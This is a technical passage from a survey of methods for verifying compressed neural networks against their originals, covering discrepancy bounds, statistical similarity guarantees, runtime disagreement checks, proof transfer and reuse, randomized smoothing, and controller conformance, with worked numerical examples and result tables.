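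A guarantee can even be empty. The earlier classifier that gives class A the score x and class B the score 0.5, for x from 0 to 1, never has a lead above 0.5, so its confidence never exceeds 0.62. Every other classifier is therefore δ-Top-1 equivalent to it at δ = 0.9, even one that always chooses the opposite class. Multiplying both scores by ten changes no decisions but raises the confidence above 0.9 wherever x is below 0.28 or above 0.72. A value of δ means little unless one knows what share of inputs reaches that confidence. Teuber and colleagues point to training methods that make a network's confidence match how often it is right, and argue that the original's confidence is already trustworthy here because the original is the reference.

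A proof about every input in the region carries over in a weakened form. Suppose a verifier proves that N′ never chooses a certain class there. Then N never chooses that class with confidence δ or more, because N′ would have to choose it too. N may still choose it with lower confidence. In the other direction, a proof that N never chooses the class shows only that N′ does not choose it on inputs where N has confidence δ or more. A device that runs only N′ cannot identify those inputs.

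### Covering most inputs instead of all

A worst-case check fails in the same way whether a compressed network's output differs too much from the original's on 0.5% of the inputs or on 10%. Li and colleagues therefore measure the share of inputs on which the two outputs stay close. They call N′ ε-γ similar to N on a region if the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the region's volume. They also call γ a confidence level, but it is unrelated to a classifier's confidence. For the example network ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and its pruned version ReLU(x), on inputs from 0 to 1, the difference exceeds 0.25 only when x is above 0.95. At ε = 0.25, γ can therefore be as high as 0.95.

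Their tool, SimCert, computes a lower limit on this share:

1. It follows both networks in lock-step and obtains two linear functions of the input, L(x) and U(x), such that N(x) − N′(x) always lies between them.
2. The difference can exceed ε in size only where U(x) is above ε or L(x) is below −ε. The share of good inputs is therefore at least 1 minus the probabilities of these two events.
3. It bounds each probability with a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how often a random quantity lies far from its average.

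SimCert replaces each neuron deleted by pruning with one that always outputs zero. Li and colleagues present this technique as new for tools that compare two networks, but VeriPrune used it in 2024.

An earlier method called PROVEN, which analyses single networks, uses Hoeffding's inequality for step 3. If a quantity varies within a range of width w, the probability that it exceeds its average by t or more is at most

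exp(−2t²/w²).

This formula ignores how the values are spread within the range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance σ² and the largest distance M from the average:

exp(−t²/(2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

Li and colleagues expect this to give a better result for compression, because the difference between a network and its compressed version usually varies little.

The worked example has one input x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with L(x) = 0.09x − 0.45, U(x) = 0.03x + 0.40 and ε = 0.5. The average of L is −0.45, so t is 0.05 for L. The average of U is 0.40, so t is 0.1 for U. The table gives the probabilities from both inequalities alongside the exact values for L and U.

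| Method | U above 0.5 | L below −0.5 | Share of inputs guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at most 0.004 | at most 0.857 | 0.139 |
| Bernstein | at most 0.021 | at most 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

A short direct calculation shows that U never exceeds 0.43 and that L is below −0.5 only when x is below −0.556, which happens for 22.2% of the inputs. The two inequalities therefore give a guarantee for less than a third as many inputs as the lines do. Bernstein's inequality is worse than Hoeffding's for U, and using the better of the two on each side would raise the guaranteed share to 0.254. The lines also prove that the difference never exceeds 0.54 for any input, but at ε = 0.54 Bernstein's inequality guarantees this for only 52% of inputs.

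With a single input, no inequality is needed. With hundreds of inputs, the exact probability is much harder to compute, and formulas like these are useful because they need only a few sums. But the example shows how loose their bounds can be, and the linear functions add further looseness because they only enclose the true difference.

The guaranteed share also depends on an assumption about which inputs will occur. The formulas assume that the inputs are independent and that their averages lie at the midpoints of their ranges, and the definition measures the share by volume, so every part of the region counts equally. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, and aircraft do not meet at uniformly random angles and speeds. If the real inputs in the example all lay between −1 and −0.6, L would be below −0.5 for all of them, and the two lines would guarantee nothing at ε = 0.5.

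Li and colleagues mostly measured the certified radius, the largest change around a given input within which the required share γ of inputs stays similar. For an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons and 15 variable pixels, Bernstein's inequality raised the average radius at γ = 99.99% from 0.021 to 0.032. The radius grew more, by 63% to 64%, for values of γ from 5% to 75%, but a guarantee that leaves out a quarter or more of the inputs is of little use. On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, Bernstein's inequality narrowed the gap between the lower and upper limits on the share of similar inputs, most clearly at small values of ε.

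The next table shows what a developer gains by giving up a guarantee that holds for every input. It covers a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons, where 30 randomly chosen pixels of the input image could vary. The worst-case radius comes from NeuroDiff.

| Pruned | ε | Radius for every input | Radius for 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius for 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
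| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

SimCert's radius is 9% to 20% larger than the worst-case radius, although the paper's discussion gives the smallest gain as 15.7%. The gain is modest, and many developers would probably prefer the smaller radius with a guarantee for every input.

A property that holds for N′ on every input may fail for N on some inputs. If N′ never exceeds c, N stays at or below c + ε on at least the share γ of the region, but the guarantee doesn't identify the exceptions. For example, the earlier network with ten inputs agrees exactly with its pruned version on more than 99.99999999% of the region, but it reaches 1.5, while the pruned version never exceeds 1. A guarantee with γ = 99.99% allows N to exceed c + ε on one input in 10,000. A controller that ran its network once a second could receive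 such an input about every three hours, if its inputs followed the assumed distribution.

### Catching disagreements while the system runs

One can detect the inputs on which two networks may disagree as they arrive and handle them differently, instead of exempting them from the guarantee. Running both N and N′ on every input would detect them but cancel the savings from compression. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, avoid running both by using the quantized network's confidence, which the device computes anyway.

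Before deployment, the tool CoMPAQt computes an upper bound on the confidence N′ can have on any input for which it chooses a different class than N. At run time, the system compares the confidence of N′ on the current input with this bound. If the confidence is higher, the two networks are certain to agree, and the system uses the answer from N′. Otherwise they may disagree, and a correction step takes over.

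The shifted copy gives class A the score x and class B the score 0.55. Its confidence can be measured by its lead, the difference between the chosen class's score and the other's. The copy disagrees with the original when x is between 0.5 and 0.55, and its lead there is at most 0.05, so the bound is 0.05. Its lead is also at most 0.05 when x is between 0.55 and 0.6, where both networks choose A. The system would therefore send a tenth of the inputs to the correction step, half of them unnecessarily.

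Small rounding errors can cause such disagreements. In one of Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's examples, a neuron multiplies the input 0.7 by the weight 0.9 and subtracts 0.63, which gives exactly zero. The 4-bit version rounds the input to 11/15 and the weight to 14/15, so the result is about 0.05, which switches the neuron on and changes the chosen class. At an input of 0.8 the rounding errors are similar, but both versions choose the same class.

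Computing the bound is the difficult part, because it has to hold for every possible input and account for rounding, which gives an 8-bit ReLU 256 steps. CoMPAQt writes both networks as a mixed-integer linear program. For each quantized neuron, it uses two yes-or-no variables to mark the ends of the neuron's range and encloses the steps between them in a parallelogram. It also adds constraints that tie each quantized neuron to its counterpart in N. The enclosure can make the bound too high but never too low, so it can cause unnecessary corrections but not missed disagreements.

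Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose two correction steps. The first keeps several versions of the network with increasing numbers of bits and uses the answer from the lowest-precision version that passes its check. This can give a guarantee for every input only if the last version always agrees with N, as N itself does. The device must store all the versions, so the method saves computation but not memory. The second uses several low-bit networks, which suits devices without enough memory for a high-precision version. If none of them passes its check, the system still gives an answer but warns the user that N might have given a different one.

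They tested both on MNIST, ACAS Xu and two tabular data sets. The first reduced computation by an average factor of 3.8 compared with the floating-point network and agreed with it on every input. Ordinary quantization reduced computation by a further factor of 1.4 but did not always agree with the original, even on the test set. The second reduced computation by a factor of 4.1 and agreed with the original on 99.994% of the test inputs. In the aircraft application, an ordinary 8-bit network could produce flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the original, while the corrected system followed the original's paths.

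The first correction step restores Top-1 equivalence for the combined system, so any property that depends only on the chosen class carries over between N and that system. This is a stronger guarantee than the other approaches give for classifiers. A proof about N′ alone is not enough, but it carries over to N if the verifier also shows that the confidence of N′ stays above the bound throughout the region. With the second correction step, the guarantee covers only the answers that come without a warning. Limits on the scores do not carry over with either step. The paper also defines the floating-point network as a function of real numbers, so the proof does not cover rounding in an installed floating-point program.

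### Retraining until the bound is small enough

The last approach changes N′ itself. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a tolerance for the difference between the two networks' outputs and retrains the compressed network until a verifier can prove that the difference stays within it.

1. Combine both networks into one that takes a shared input and outputs N(x) − N′(x), as in a product network.
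2. Compute a set that contains every output this combined network can produce on the region. Whenever a neuron can be on or off, the method splits the set in two, so the number of sets can grow exponentially.
3. If the set lies within the tolerance, stop. Otherwise, read off the largest difference for each output.
4. Run N′ on sample inputs, add a fraction 1/α of the largest difference to each of its outputs, and retrain N′ towards these new targets. Then return to step 1.

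One could instead train N′ directly on the outputs of N, as in distillation. Mo and colleagues argue that this tends to cause overfitting and lower the network's accuracy, so they move the targets gradually.

Their targets have a weakness, because step 4 adds the same amount for every input, even where the networks already agree. For example, the outputs of the example network and ReLU(x) differ by at most 0.5 for x from 0 to 1. With α = 2, the first round trains N′ towards x + 0.25. If the training succeeds, the largest difference falls to 0.25, but N′ is now off by 0.25 on the nine tenths of the region where it used to be exact. A second round would add another 0.125 and raise the largest difference to 0.375. So whether the loop reaches the tolerance depends on the step size and on how the difference varies across the region.

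Mo and colleagues give the loop a time limit so that it always ends. It returns the latest network whether or not that network meets the tolerance, so the user has to check why the loop stopped. The method computes the bound for the retrained network, so the guarantee does not depend on how well the retraining works, and retraining on samples is acceptable.

If the loop ends because the two networks' outputs provably differ by no more than a tolerance d, numerical limits proved for the smaller network also hold for the original, loosened by d, for every input in the region. The proof has to be about the repaired network, because retraining changes the weights and a proof about N′ from before the repair no longer applies. A discrepancy bound such as d does not by itself guarantee that the two networks choose the same class.

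## Carrying a proof from one network to the other

A proof about a compressed network N′ also covers its original N if it leaves enough room for the difference between the two. Suppose a verifier has proved two statements for every x in the same region:

1. N′(x) ≤ c − ε.
2. N(x) − N′(x) ≤ ε.

Adding them gives

N(x) = N′(x) + (N(x) − N′(x)) ≤ (c − ε) + ε = c.

Here both statements cover the whole region, so the conclusion does too. The transfer that failed for pruned networks used a test on a data set instead of the second statement.

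The example network N(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) has the pruned version N′(x) = ReLU(x), with x from 0 to 1. N′ never exceeds 1 and ε is 0.5, so by the rule N never exceeds 1.5. The bound "at most 1.6" transfers because N′ satisfies it with a margin of 0.6, which is more than ε, but "at most 1.2" does not transfer because the margin is only 0.2, and N violates that bound.

A property can still hold when the margin is too small to prove it. The mirror network ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) never exceeds 0.9, but it also differs from ReLU(x) by at most 0.5, so the rule with ε = 0.5 again proves only "at most 1.5". The bound is loose because the rule uses a single number for the difference in both directions. An upper limit depends only on how far N can lie above N′, and the mirror network never lies above ReLU(x). Lock-step analysis gives a range for the difference, here −0.5 to 0, and its upper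 end proves "at most 1" without any margin.

For a classifier, the chosen class of N′ must lead every other class by more than 2ε throughout the region, because each of the two scores being compared can differ by up to ε between the networks. More generally, if a property limits a weighted sum of scores, the allowance is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This gives 2ε for a lead, whose weights are 1 and −1, 10ε for the sum of ten scores, and ε for their average.

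A direct bound on the change in the lead can be tighter than the 2ε rule. The earlier classifier gives class A the score x and class B the score 0.5, and its shifted copy gives B 0.55. With ε = 0.05, the 2ε rule cannot determine the original's choice for x between 0.45 and 0.65. But A's lead is always exactly 0.05 larger in the original than in the copy, so adding 0.05 to the copy's lead gives the original's choice for every x, including those between 0.5 and 0.55, where the two classifiers disagree.

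### What has to match

The proof about the pruned network and the discrepancy bound must both cover the whole region of the property. For example, the pruned network never exceeds 2 on inputs from 0 to 2, while the discrepancy bound of 0.5 is for inputs from 0 to 1. Adding the two bounds would wrongly suggest that N never exceeds 2.5 on inputs from 0 to 2, since N(2) is 7.5. A discrepancy bound for a larger region also holds on every part of it, but it is usually looser than necessary there.

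The proof about the smaller network and the bound on the difference between the two networks must concern the same output and measure distance in the same way. Adding 100 to every score of a classifier leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged, so two networks can have identical probabilities while their scores differ by 100. A bound on the difference in probabilities therefore isn't enough to carry a limit on a score from one network to the other.

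An error in the allowance makes the rule unsound. Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, state the rule for whole sets of outputs. They define ρ as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs on the same input, and claim that every output of N lies within ρ/2 of the output set of N′. By their definition, the bound should be ρ, not ρ/2. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and N′ never exceeds 1, so the ρ/2 bound would imply that N never exceeds 1.25.

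N′ has to be the same function in both statements, including its rounding, and the N in the second has to be the network that actually runs. In FANC's experiments, Ugare and colleagues stored weights as 8-bit integers but converted them back to floating point before computing. A bound for such a network does not cover a chip that also rounds the activations. If one of the proofs assumes exact real numbers and the program rounds, the margin has to cover the rounding error as well.

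### A compressed network plus its bound is an abstract network

The second statement can be rearranged to N(x) ≤ N′(x) + ε, which is the condition for an over-approximation. So

N̂(x) = N′(x) + ε

is an abstract network for N, and building it only requires adding ε to the bias of the output. For the example, this gives ReLU(x) + 0.5, the same network that Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation produced by replacing the second neuron with its upper bound. With a range instead of a single number, the result is ReLU(x) + [0, 0.5], as in the method of Ladner and Althoff.

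Whether a smaller network is an abstraction therefore doesn't depend on how it was made. Magnitude pruning gives no guarantee, but proving a bound on the pruned network's error afterwards provides one. The methods that build N̂ by merging or freezing neurons compute the allowance during construction and can avoid steps that would make it large. An ordinary pruning tool chooses which weights to remove without considering the worst-case error, so the allowance may be too large to be useful.

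In either case, making N̂ smaller tends to increase its error. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (2021) describes this trade-off when merging neurons that behave alike. Merging only neurons that behave identically preserves the network's function but may not shrink it much. A looser requirement shrinks the network further but makes the verification result less precise.

Refinement also works as it does for other abstract networks. After a spurious counterexample, one can add neurons back to N′ or split the region and compute a separate bound for each part. Take the mirror network and the property "at most 0.95". Over the whole region, ReLU(x) reaches 1 and the difference can be zero, so the proof fails. After a cut at x = 0.95:

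- On the left, ReLU(x) is at most 0.95 and the mirror network never lies above it.
- On the right, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and the mirror network lies at least 0.25 below it, so its output is at most 0.75.

The property holds on both parts, and the pruned network was enough to prove it even though that network violates the property itself.

### Whether the detour saves any work

The second statement is partly about N, so proving it requires some analysis of N, which one hoped to avoid. If the whole approach saves no work, it would be simpler to verify N directly.

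This objection is correct for the crudest way of bounding the difference. Suppose one proves separately that N never exceeds u and that N′ lies between l′ and u′. The difference N − N′ is then at most u − l′, and the margin rule gives

N(x) ≤ u′ + (u − l′).

Since u′ is at least l′, this limit is never lower than u, which was already a proved limit for N. So every property that transfers this way was already provable for N. For the example network and its quantized copy, this limit is 2.71, while the direct bound is 1.5.

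Analysing both networks together avoids this circularity but can take a lot of computation. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, do this with a product network, and an exact analysis of the product network must cover every neuron in both N and N′. For a single property of a single pair, verifying N directly will usually be less work.

Lock-step analysis weakens the objection because it needs only rough bounds on the values in N. But an ε that takes little computation to find tends to be large. With NeuroDiff's average bound of 1.30 on its largest MNIST network, the top score would have to lead by more than 2.6 in a classifier whose scores typically lie between −10 and 10. Many robust images will not have such a lead throughout their neighbourhood.

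The detour through N′ is more promising if the same bound ε can be used for many properties. Suppose that verifying a property takes 60 minutes on N and 10 minutes on N′, and that computing ε once takes 200 minutes. For four properties, both routes take 240 minutes, and for five or more the detour is faster. If only half of the properties have a large enough margin and the others have to be verified on N, the detour is faster only for eleven or more. If fewer than one in six proofs transfer, the detour is always slower, because the time spent on N′ exceeds the time saved on N.

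This calculation assumes that one region covers all the properties. For local robustness, each image has its own neighbourhood, and a single bound for all of them may be far too loose.

A controller fits the assumption better because the same network runs at every time step. Xiang and Shao (2023) compute ρ for a controller once, then use the smaller network plus its allowance to calculate which states an adaptive cruise control system can reach. They report that this greatly shortened the verification. The calculation is sound only if it uses the full radius ρ and the controller's inputs stay in the region for which ρ was computed.

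The other favourable case is **many versions of one network**. A developer verifies N once and then carries the proof to each compressed or updated version, so the roles of N and N′ are reversed. This saves time if bounding the difference is faster than verifying the new version, which is most plausible for small changes, such as 16-bit rounding, in a network that is slow to verify. It can save little time on the ACAS Xu networks, since the best current verifiers settle each standard problem within two minutes.

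Successive updates can use up the proof's margin. If each version's output differs from the previous one's by at most 0.1, three updates can shift the output by up to 0.3. A proof with a margin of 0.3 therefore covers the third updated version but not the fourth. For the fourth, the developer has to either bound its difference from the original directly, which may give less than the summed bound of 0.4, or produce a new proof.

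### Reusing the steps of a proof

FANC, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, also serves developers who make many versions of a network. It reuses intermediate steps from an earlier proof to prove the property again for the new network, rather than transferring the proof's conclusion, and it doesn't use a discrepancy bound.

The intermediate steps are regions of values at one of the hidden layers, called templates. A template is valid for a network if every set of values inside it leads to an output with the required property. The method has four steps:

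1. Around a given image, find the largest pixel changes for which a verifier can still prove the property of N, and record the range of every neuron at layer k. This box is the template. FANC makes several per image by letting only one patch of pixels vary at a time.
2. Run the unchanged image through the first k layers of N′ and widen the template so that it includes a small box around the result.
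3. Send the widened template through the remaining layers of N′. If the analysis can't prove the property, discard the template.
4. For each input region to be verified, compute the ranges at layer k of N′. If they lie inside a valid template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, continue the analysis to the output.

In the example network N, let h₁ and h₂ be the values of the hidden neurons, and let the property be "at most 1.6". The output of N is h₁ + 5h₂, so the box with h₁ up to 1 and h₂ up to 0.12 is a valid template. The output of the quantized copy is 0.714h₁ + 5h₂, which never exceeds 1.314 in this box, so the template is valid for the copy too. Inputs from 0 to 1 produce values of h₂ up to 0.1, which lie inside the box, so the copy has the property. If rounding had turned the weight 5 into 6, the output could reach 1.72 in this box, and FANC would discard the template. The ordinary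 analysis would still prove the property, since 1 + 6 × 0.1 is 1.6.

The result's soundness depends on the third step. The proof about N′ would still be correct if the template came from an unrelated network or from guesswork. Ugare and colleagues also measure how much the two networks' layers differ, but only on sample data. This measurement helps predict the speedup and is not used in the proof.

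They point out that bounds on the difference between two networks can't prove on their own that the approximate one is robust. The bounds can prove it when combined with a proof that N's margin is more than 2ε. If the margin is too small, this method proves nothing, whereas FANC falls back on the ordinary verifier and proves at least as many properties as that verifier would alone.

The experiments used networks trained for robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the verifier DeepZ as the baseline. Networks quantized to 16 or 8 bits had a median speedup of 1.55 and a maximum of 4.1, while pruned networks had a median of 1.48 and a maximum of 2.8. The table shows how the speedup changed as pruning removed more weights. In the convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, only the fully connected layers were pruned.

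| Weights pruned | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 2.77 | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.44 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

The first row is the original network, where nothing had to transfer. Its speedup comes from sharing templates among the hundreds of input regions that belong to one image, such as the 729 positions of a 2 by 2 patch on an MNIST picture. Transfer saves the time needed to make new templates. On the fully connected MNIST network, making them took about 11 seconds, as long as the rest of FANC's verification, while DeepZ alone took about 32 seconds. With new templates for every version, the speedup would have been about 1.4 instead of 2.8.

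The figures in the table exclude the time taken to make templates. When that time is included, verifying the original and nine pruned versions was 1.36 to 1.73 times as fast as with DeepZ, depending on the network. Verifying an original and one quantized version was 0.99 to 2.35 times as fast. FANC does not help if every pixel may change slightly, because each image then has too few input regions for the templates to save more time than they take to make.

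### When stored regions don't help

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study when templates save time on a single network. In their model, a verifier handles many input regions for a network with L layers, and a share ρ of the regions match a template at layer k. If every layer takes equally long, then

speedup = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L),

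where the overhead is the time for making and comparing templates, as a fraction of the ordinary verification time. With seven layers, a template at layer 2, 80% of the regions matching and an overhead of 5%, the speedup is about 2.1. If no region matches, verification becomes about 5% slower.

The share that matches depends largely on which neurons can switch between on and off. A template has to contain the ranges of every region it covers, so any neuron that can switch in one of those regions can also switch in the template. If each of 20 regions has ten such neurons, all different, a template for all 20 has at least 200. Each one makes the analysis less precise, so the template may be too coarse to prove the property. Das and colleagues therefore measure the share of jointly stable neurons, which are those that can't switch in at least a given fraction of the regions.

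Templates will probably fail if few neurons are jointly stable, and they can fail even if most are. In some CIFAR-10 networks, most neurons in the early layers were jointly stable, but few regions matched a template because the neurons' ranges were still too different. Matches were generally more common in later layers and in networks trained for this kind of proof.

Their tool, FastCert, tries several layers and numbers of templates on 200 sample regions per image, then uses the combinations the model predicts will save time, or no templates. They compared it with an earlier strategy that always places one template at each of layers 2 and 3. The task was to prove that changing any three pixels can't change the class, with up to 75,000 input regions per image.

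| Network, using DeepZ | Regions matched, fixed strategy | Regions matched, FastCert | Speedup, fixed strategy | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large, trained for provable robustness | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, trained on attacked images | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy over all 48 combinations of network, data set and method. A separately posted abstract by Das and colleagues gives 1.3, but 1.13 fits the paper's averages of 1.10 and 1.17 for its two methods of computing ranges. Where templates were useless, the fixed strategy slowed verification by 10.1% on average and FastCert by 1.6%.

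These results concern sharing among input regions, not between networks, but FANC's speedup depends on the same kind of match. FANC's tests included only robustly trained networks because verification mostly failed on the others, so its median speedups probably overstate what a developer would get with an arbitrary network.

### The same rule with probabilities

A version of the margin rule also works for networks far too large for the verifiers above, but it gives a weaker kind of guarantee. Randomized smoothing turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each and returns the most common class.

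Let p be a lower limit on the probability that f chooses the top class under this noise, and q an upper limit on the probability of any other class. If p is larger than q, the answer of g stays the same for every change to the image with a Euclidean length of up to

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. In practice p comes from sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

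Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, carry such a guarantee from f to a compressed version f′. They estimate an upper bound ζ on the probability that f and f′ choose different classes for the same noisy image. Switching to f′ can therefore lower the top class's probability, or raise any rival's, by at most ζ. The guarantee for f′ uses p − ζ and q + ζ in place of p and q, so the top class must lead by more than 2ζ, just as a proved lead has to exceed 2ε.

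The guaranteed radius shrinks only slightly when the two networks rarely disagree. With σ = 1, p = 0.8, q = 0.2 and ζ = 0.01, it falls from 0.84 to 0.81. In the paper's measurements on two large image classifiers, the average ζ was between 0.006 and 0.010, both after 8-bit quantization and after pruning a tenth of the weights.

Since ζ is close to zero, estimating it takes far fewer samples than estimating p again for f′. Estimating a probability to within half a percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 41,500 samples if the true value is 0.05, but 216,900 if it is 0.5. The method also stores the random seeds and the answers from the first run, so only f′ has to process the noisy images. If p is close to 1, estimating it directly for f′ is just as easy, so the method does that instead. The highest speedup over starting from scratch was 4.1 times.

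This avoids much of the objection about computation, because sampling treats both networks as black boxes and never bounds their neurons. But the result holds only with high confidence, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each answer, not to a single run of f or f′.

### Controllers in a loop

A discrepancy bound ε limits how much two networks' outputs differ on the same input, but a controller's output changes the inputs it receives later. Suppose a developer has proved that a rocket steered by N never reaches an unsafe state, and an updated network N′ then replaces N. The first command from N′ differs from N's by at most ε. The rocket is then in a slightly different state than it would be under N, so at the second step the two networks receive different inputs, and ε no longer limits the difference between their commands.

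Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, therefore use a condition that allows for different inputs. Two networks are (L, ε)-conformant on a region if

‖N(x) − N′(y)‖ ≤ L·‖x − y‖ + ε for all x and y in it.

With x = y, this is an ordinary discrepancy bound. Conversely, a discrepancy bound ε implies conformance if a bound on the slope of either network is also known. The pruned network ReLU(x) has a slope of at most 1 and stays within 0.5 of the example network N, so the pair is (1, 0.5)-conformant even though the slope of N reaches 6.

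Let the state of the system change from one step to the next according to x ↦ Ax + Bu, where u is the controller's command and A and B are fixed matrices. If both systems start in the same state and dₖ is the distance between their states after k steps, then

dₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖A‖·dₖ + ‖B‖·(L·dₖ + ε) = r·dₖ + ‖B‖·ε, with r = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖·L.

Starting from d₀ = 0, this adds up to a geometric series:

dₖ ≤ ‖B‖·ε·(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r).

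If r is below 1, the distance never exceeds ‖B‖·ε/(1 − r). If r is 1, the bound is k·‖B‖·ε, and if r is above 1, it grows exponentially with k. By the margin rule applied to states, if the system with N is farther than dₖ from every unsafe state at step k, the system with N′ is safe at that step. Both systems must also remain in the region where the networks are conformant.

Habeeb and colleagues tried this on two versions of a rocket-landing system with L = 1, ε = 2 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. In one, ‖A‖ is 0.801, so r is 0.901. The bound on the distance is 1.31 after 10 steps and never exceeds about 2.02. In the other, ‖A‖ is 1.001, so r is 1.101, and the bound is 3.20 after 10 steps but about 30,000 after 100. The rocket starts at a height of 60, so the second bound is useless for a long descent. When they simulated pairs of controllers, the actual distances were always smaller than the bounds, and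 the bounds were tighter when r was below 1.

To check conformance, they merge the two networks into one that takes both inputs and computes two distances, one between the inputs and one between the commands. An existing verifier then searches for a violation. The verifier usually found violations within seconds, while proofs took longer and became slower as the networks grew. For eight pairs of small aircraft-collision networks, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, every check took less than a second.

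Xiang and Shao's 2023 approach doesn't need L because it doesn't compare two separate runs. At each step, it takes the set of states the system may be in, computes the set of commands N′ could give there, and widens that set by ρ. The widened set includes every command N could give in those states, so the next set of states again contains every state that the system with N can reach. But the approach requires computing these sets for the whole run, whereas Habeeb and colleagues want to reuse sets already computed for the old controller.

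## Distilled students and the systems they replace

Distillation usually trains the student from random initial weights, so its neurons need not correspond to any in the teacher. Even a student that closely matches its teacher's outputs may compute them differently, in which case comparing the two networks layer by layer loses its advantage.

### Comparing networks whose neurons don't correspond

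Let the example network N(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) be the teacher, with x from 0 to 1, and suppose training produced the student

N′(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.85).

As x rises, the student's first neuron falls and the teacher's rises. But 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x on this region, so the two outputs are identical up to x = 0.85. Above that, the student's output is higher by at most 0.2. The table gives the true range of N′ − N and the ranges that two methods prove with plain intervals.

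| Method | Range of the difference |
|---|---|
| Separate ranges, subtracted | −1.5 to 1.6 |
| Lock-step, with neurons paired in order | −2.1 to 2.2 |
| True range | 0 to 0.2 |

Lock-step analysis does worse than separate ranges here, as it did for the example network with its neurons swapped. This time, reordering the neurons doesn't help, because no neuron in the student does what ReLU(x) does in the teacher. A tool that keeps formulas instead of ranges would find the cancellation, since both first neurons are always on. In a deeper network, where many neurons can switch on or off, the tool would lose much of the cancellation.

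The remaining methods describe both networks in full and don't pair their neurons. Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz did this in 2020 with MILPEquiv, which writes both networks and the claim of equivalence as one mixed-integer linear program. As Teuber and colleagues report, it worked well on small problems, such as two digit classifiers with 84 ReLUs in total. Their own tool of 2021, NNEquiv, uses geometric path enumeration:

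1. Send the whole input region through N. Wherever a neuron can switch, split the region into the part where it is on and the part where it is off.
2. N is linear on each resulting piece. Send each piece through N′ and split it again in the same way.
3. Both networks are linear on each final piece, so their difference is too, and a linear program finds its largest value there.

In the example, N splits the region at 0.9 and the student splits it again at 0.85. The largest differences on the three pieces are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the method finds the exact bound. It also shows that the student is never below the teacher. Since the student never exceeds 1.6, the teacher doesn't either, and the proof of this limit transfers without a margin.

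The number of pieces can grow exponentially, as in Mo and colleagues' method, so NNEquiv first uses an approximate shape to enclose the outputs of neurons that can switch, and splits only where the approximation is too loose. On nine pairs of networks, this and other improvements reduced the total time from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. The next table shows some of these pairs, with a time limit of three hours. The digit classifiers take images of only 8 by 8 pixels.

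| Pair of networks | Claim | NNEquiv | MILPEquiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network 1,1 and a smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | timed out |
| ACAS Xu network 1,2 and a smaller student | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| ACAS Xu network 1,1 and a retrained copy | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | timed out |
| Digit classifiers, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digit classifiers, medium | Top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digit classifiers, largest | Top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

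These conditions favour an equivalence proof, because Teuber and colleagues trained the pairs to be likely equivalent on some part of the input space, then picked regions that were hard but feasible for the first version of their tool. An ε of 15 would be too loose for most proofs, because the student's top class would have to lead by more than 30.

The retrained copy has the same architecture as its original, so ReluDiff applies to it too. ReluDiff had worked well on the 16-bit copies, whose weights differed from the originals' by 0.00009 on average. The retrained networks' weights differed by 0.48 on average, and ReluDiff could not prove the bound ε = 0.05 for them.

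Most students will disagree with their teachers somewhere, so a tool that finds disagreements quickly is also useful. Teuber and colleagues tested tools on 900 regions known to contain a disagreement, allowing two minutes per region. NNEquiv found a disagreement in 890 regions and MILPEquiv in 305.

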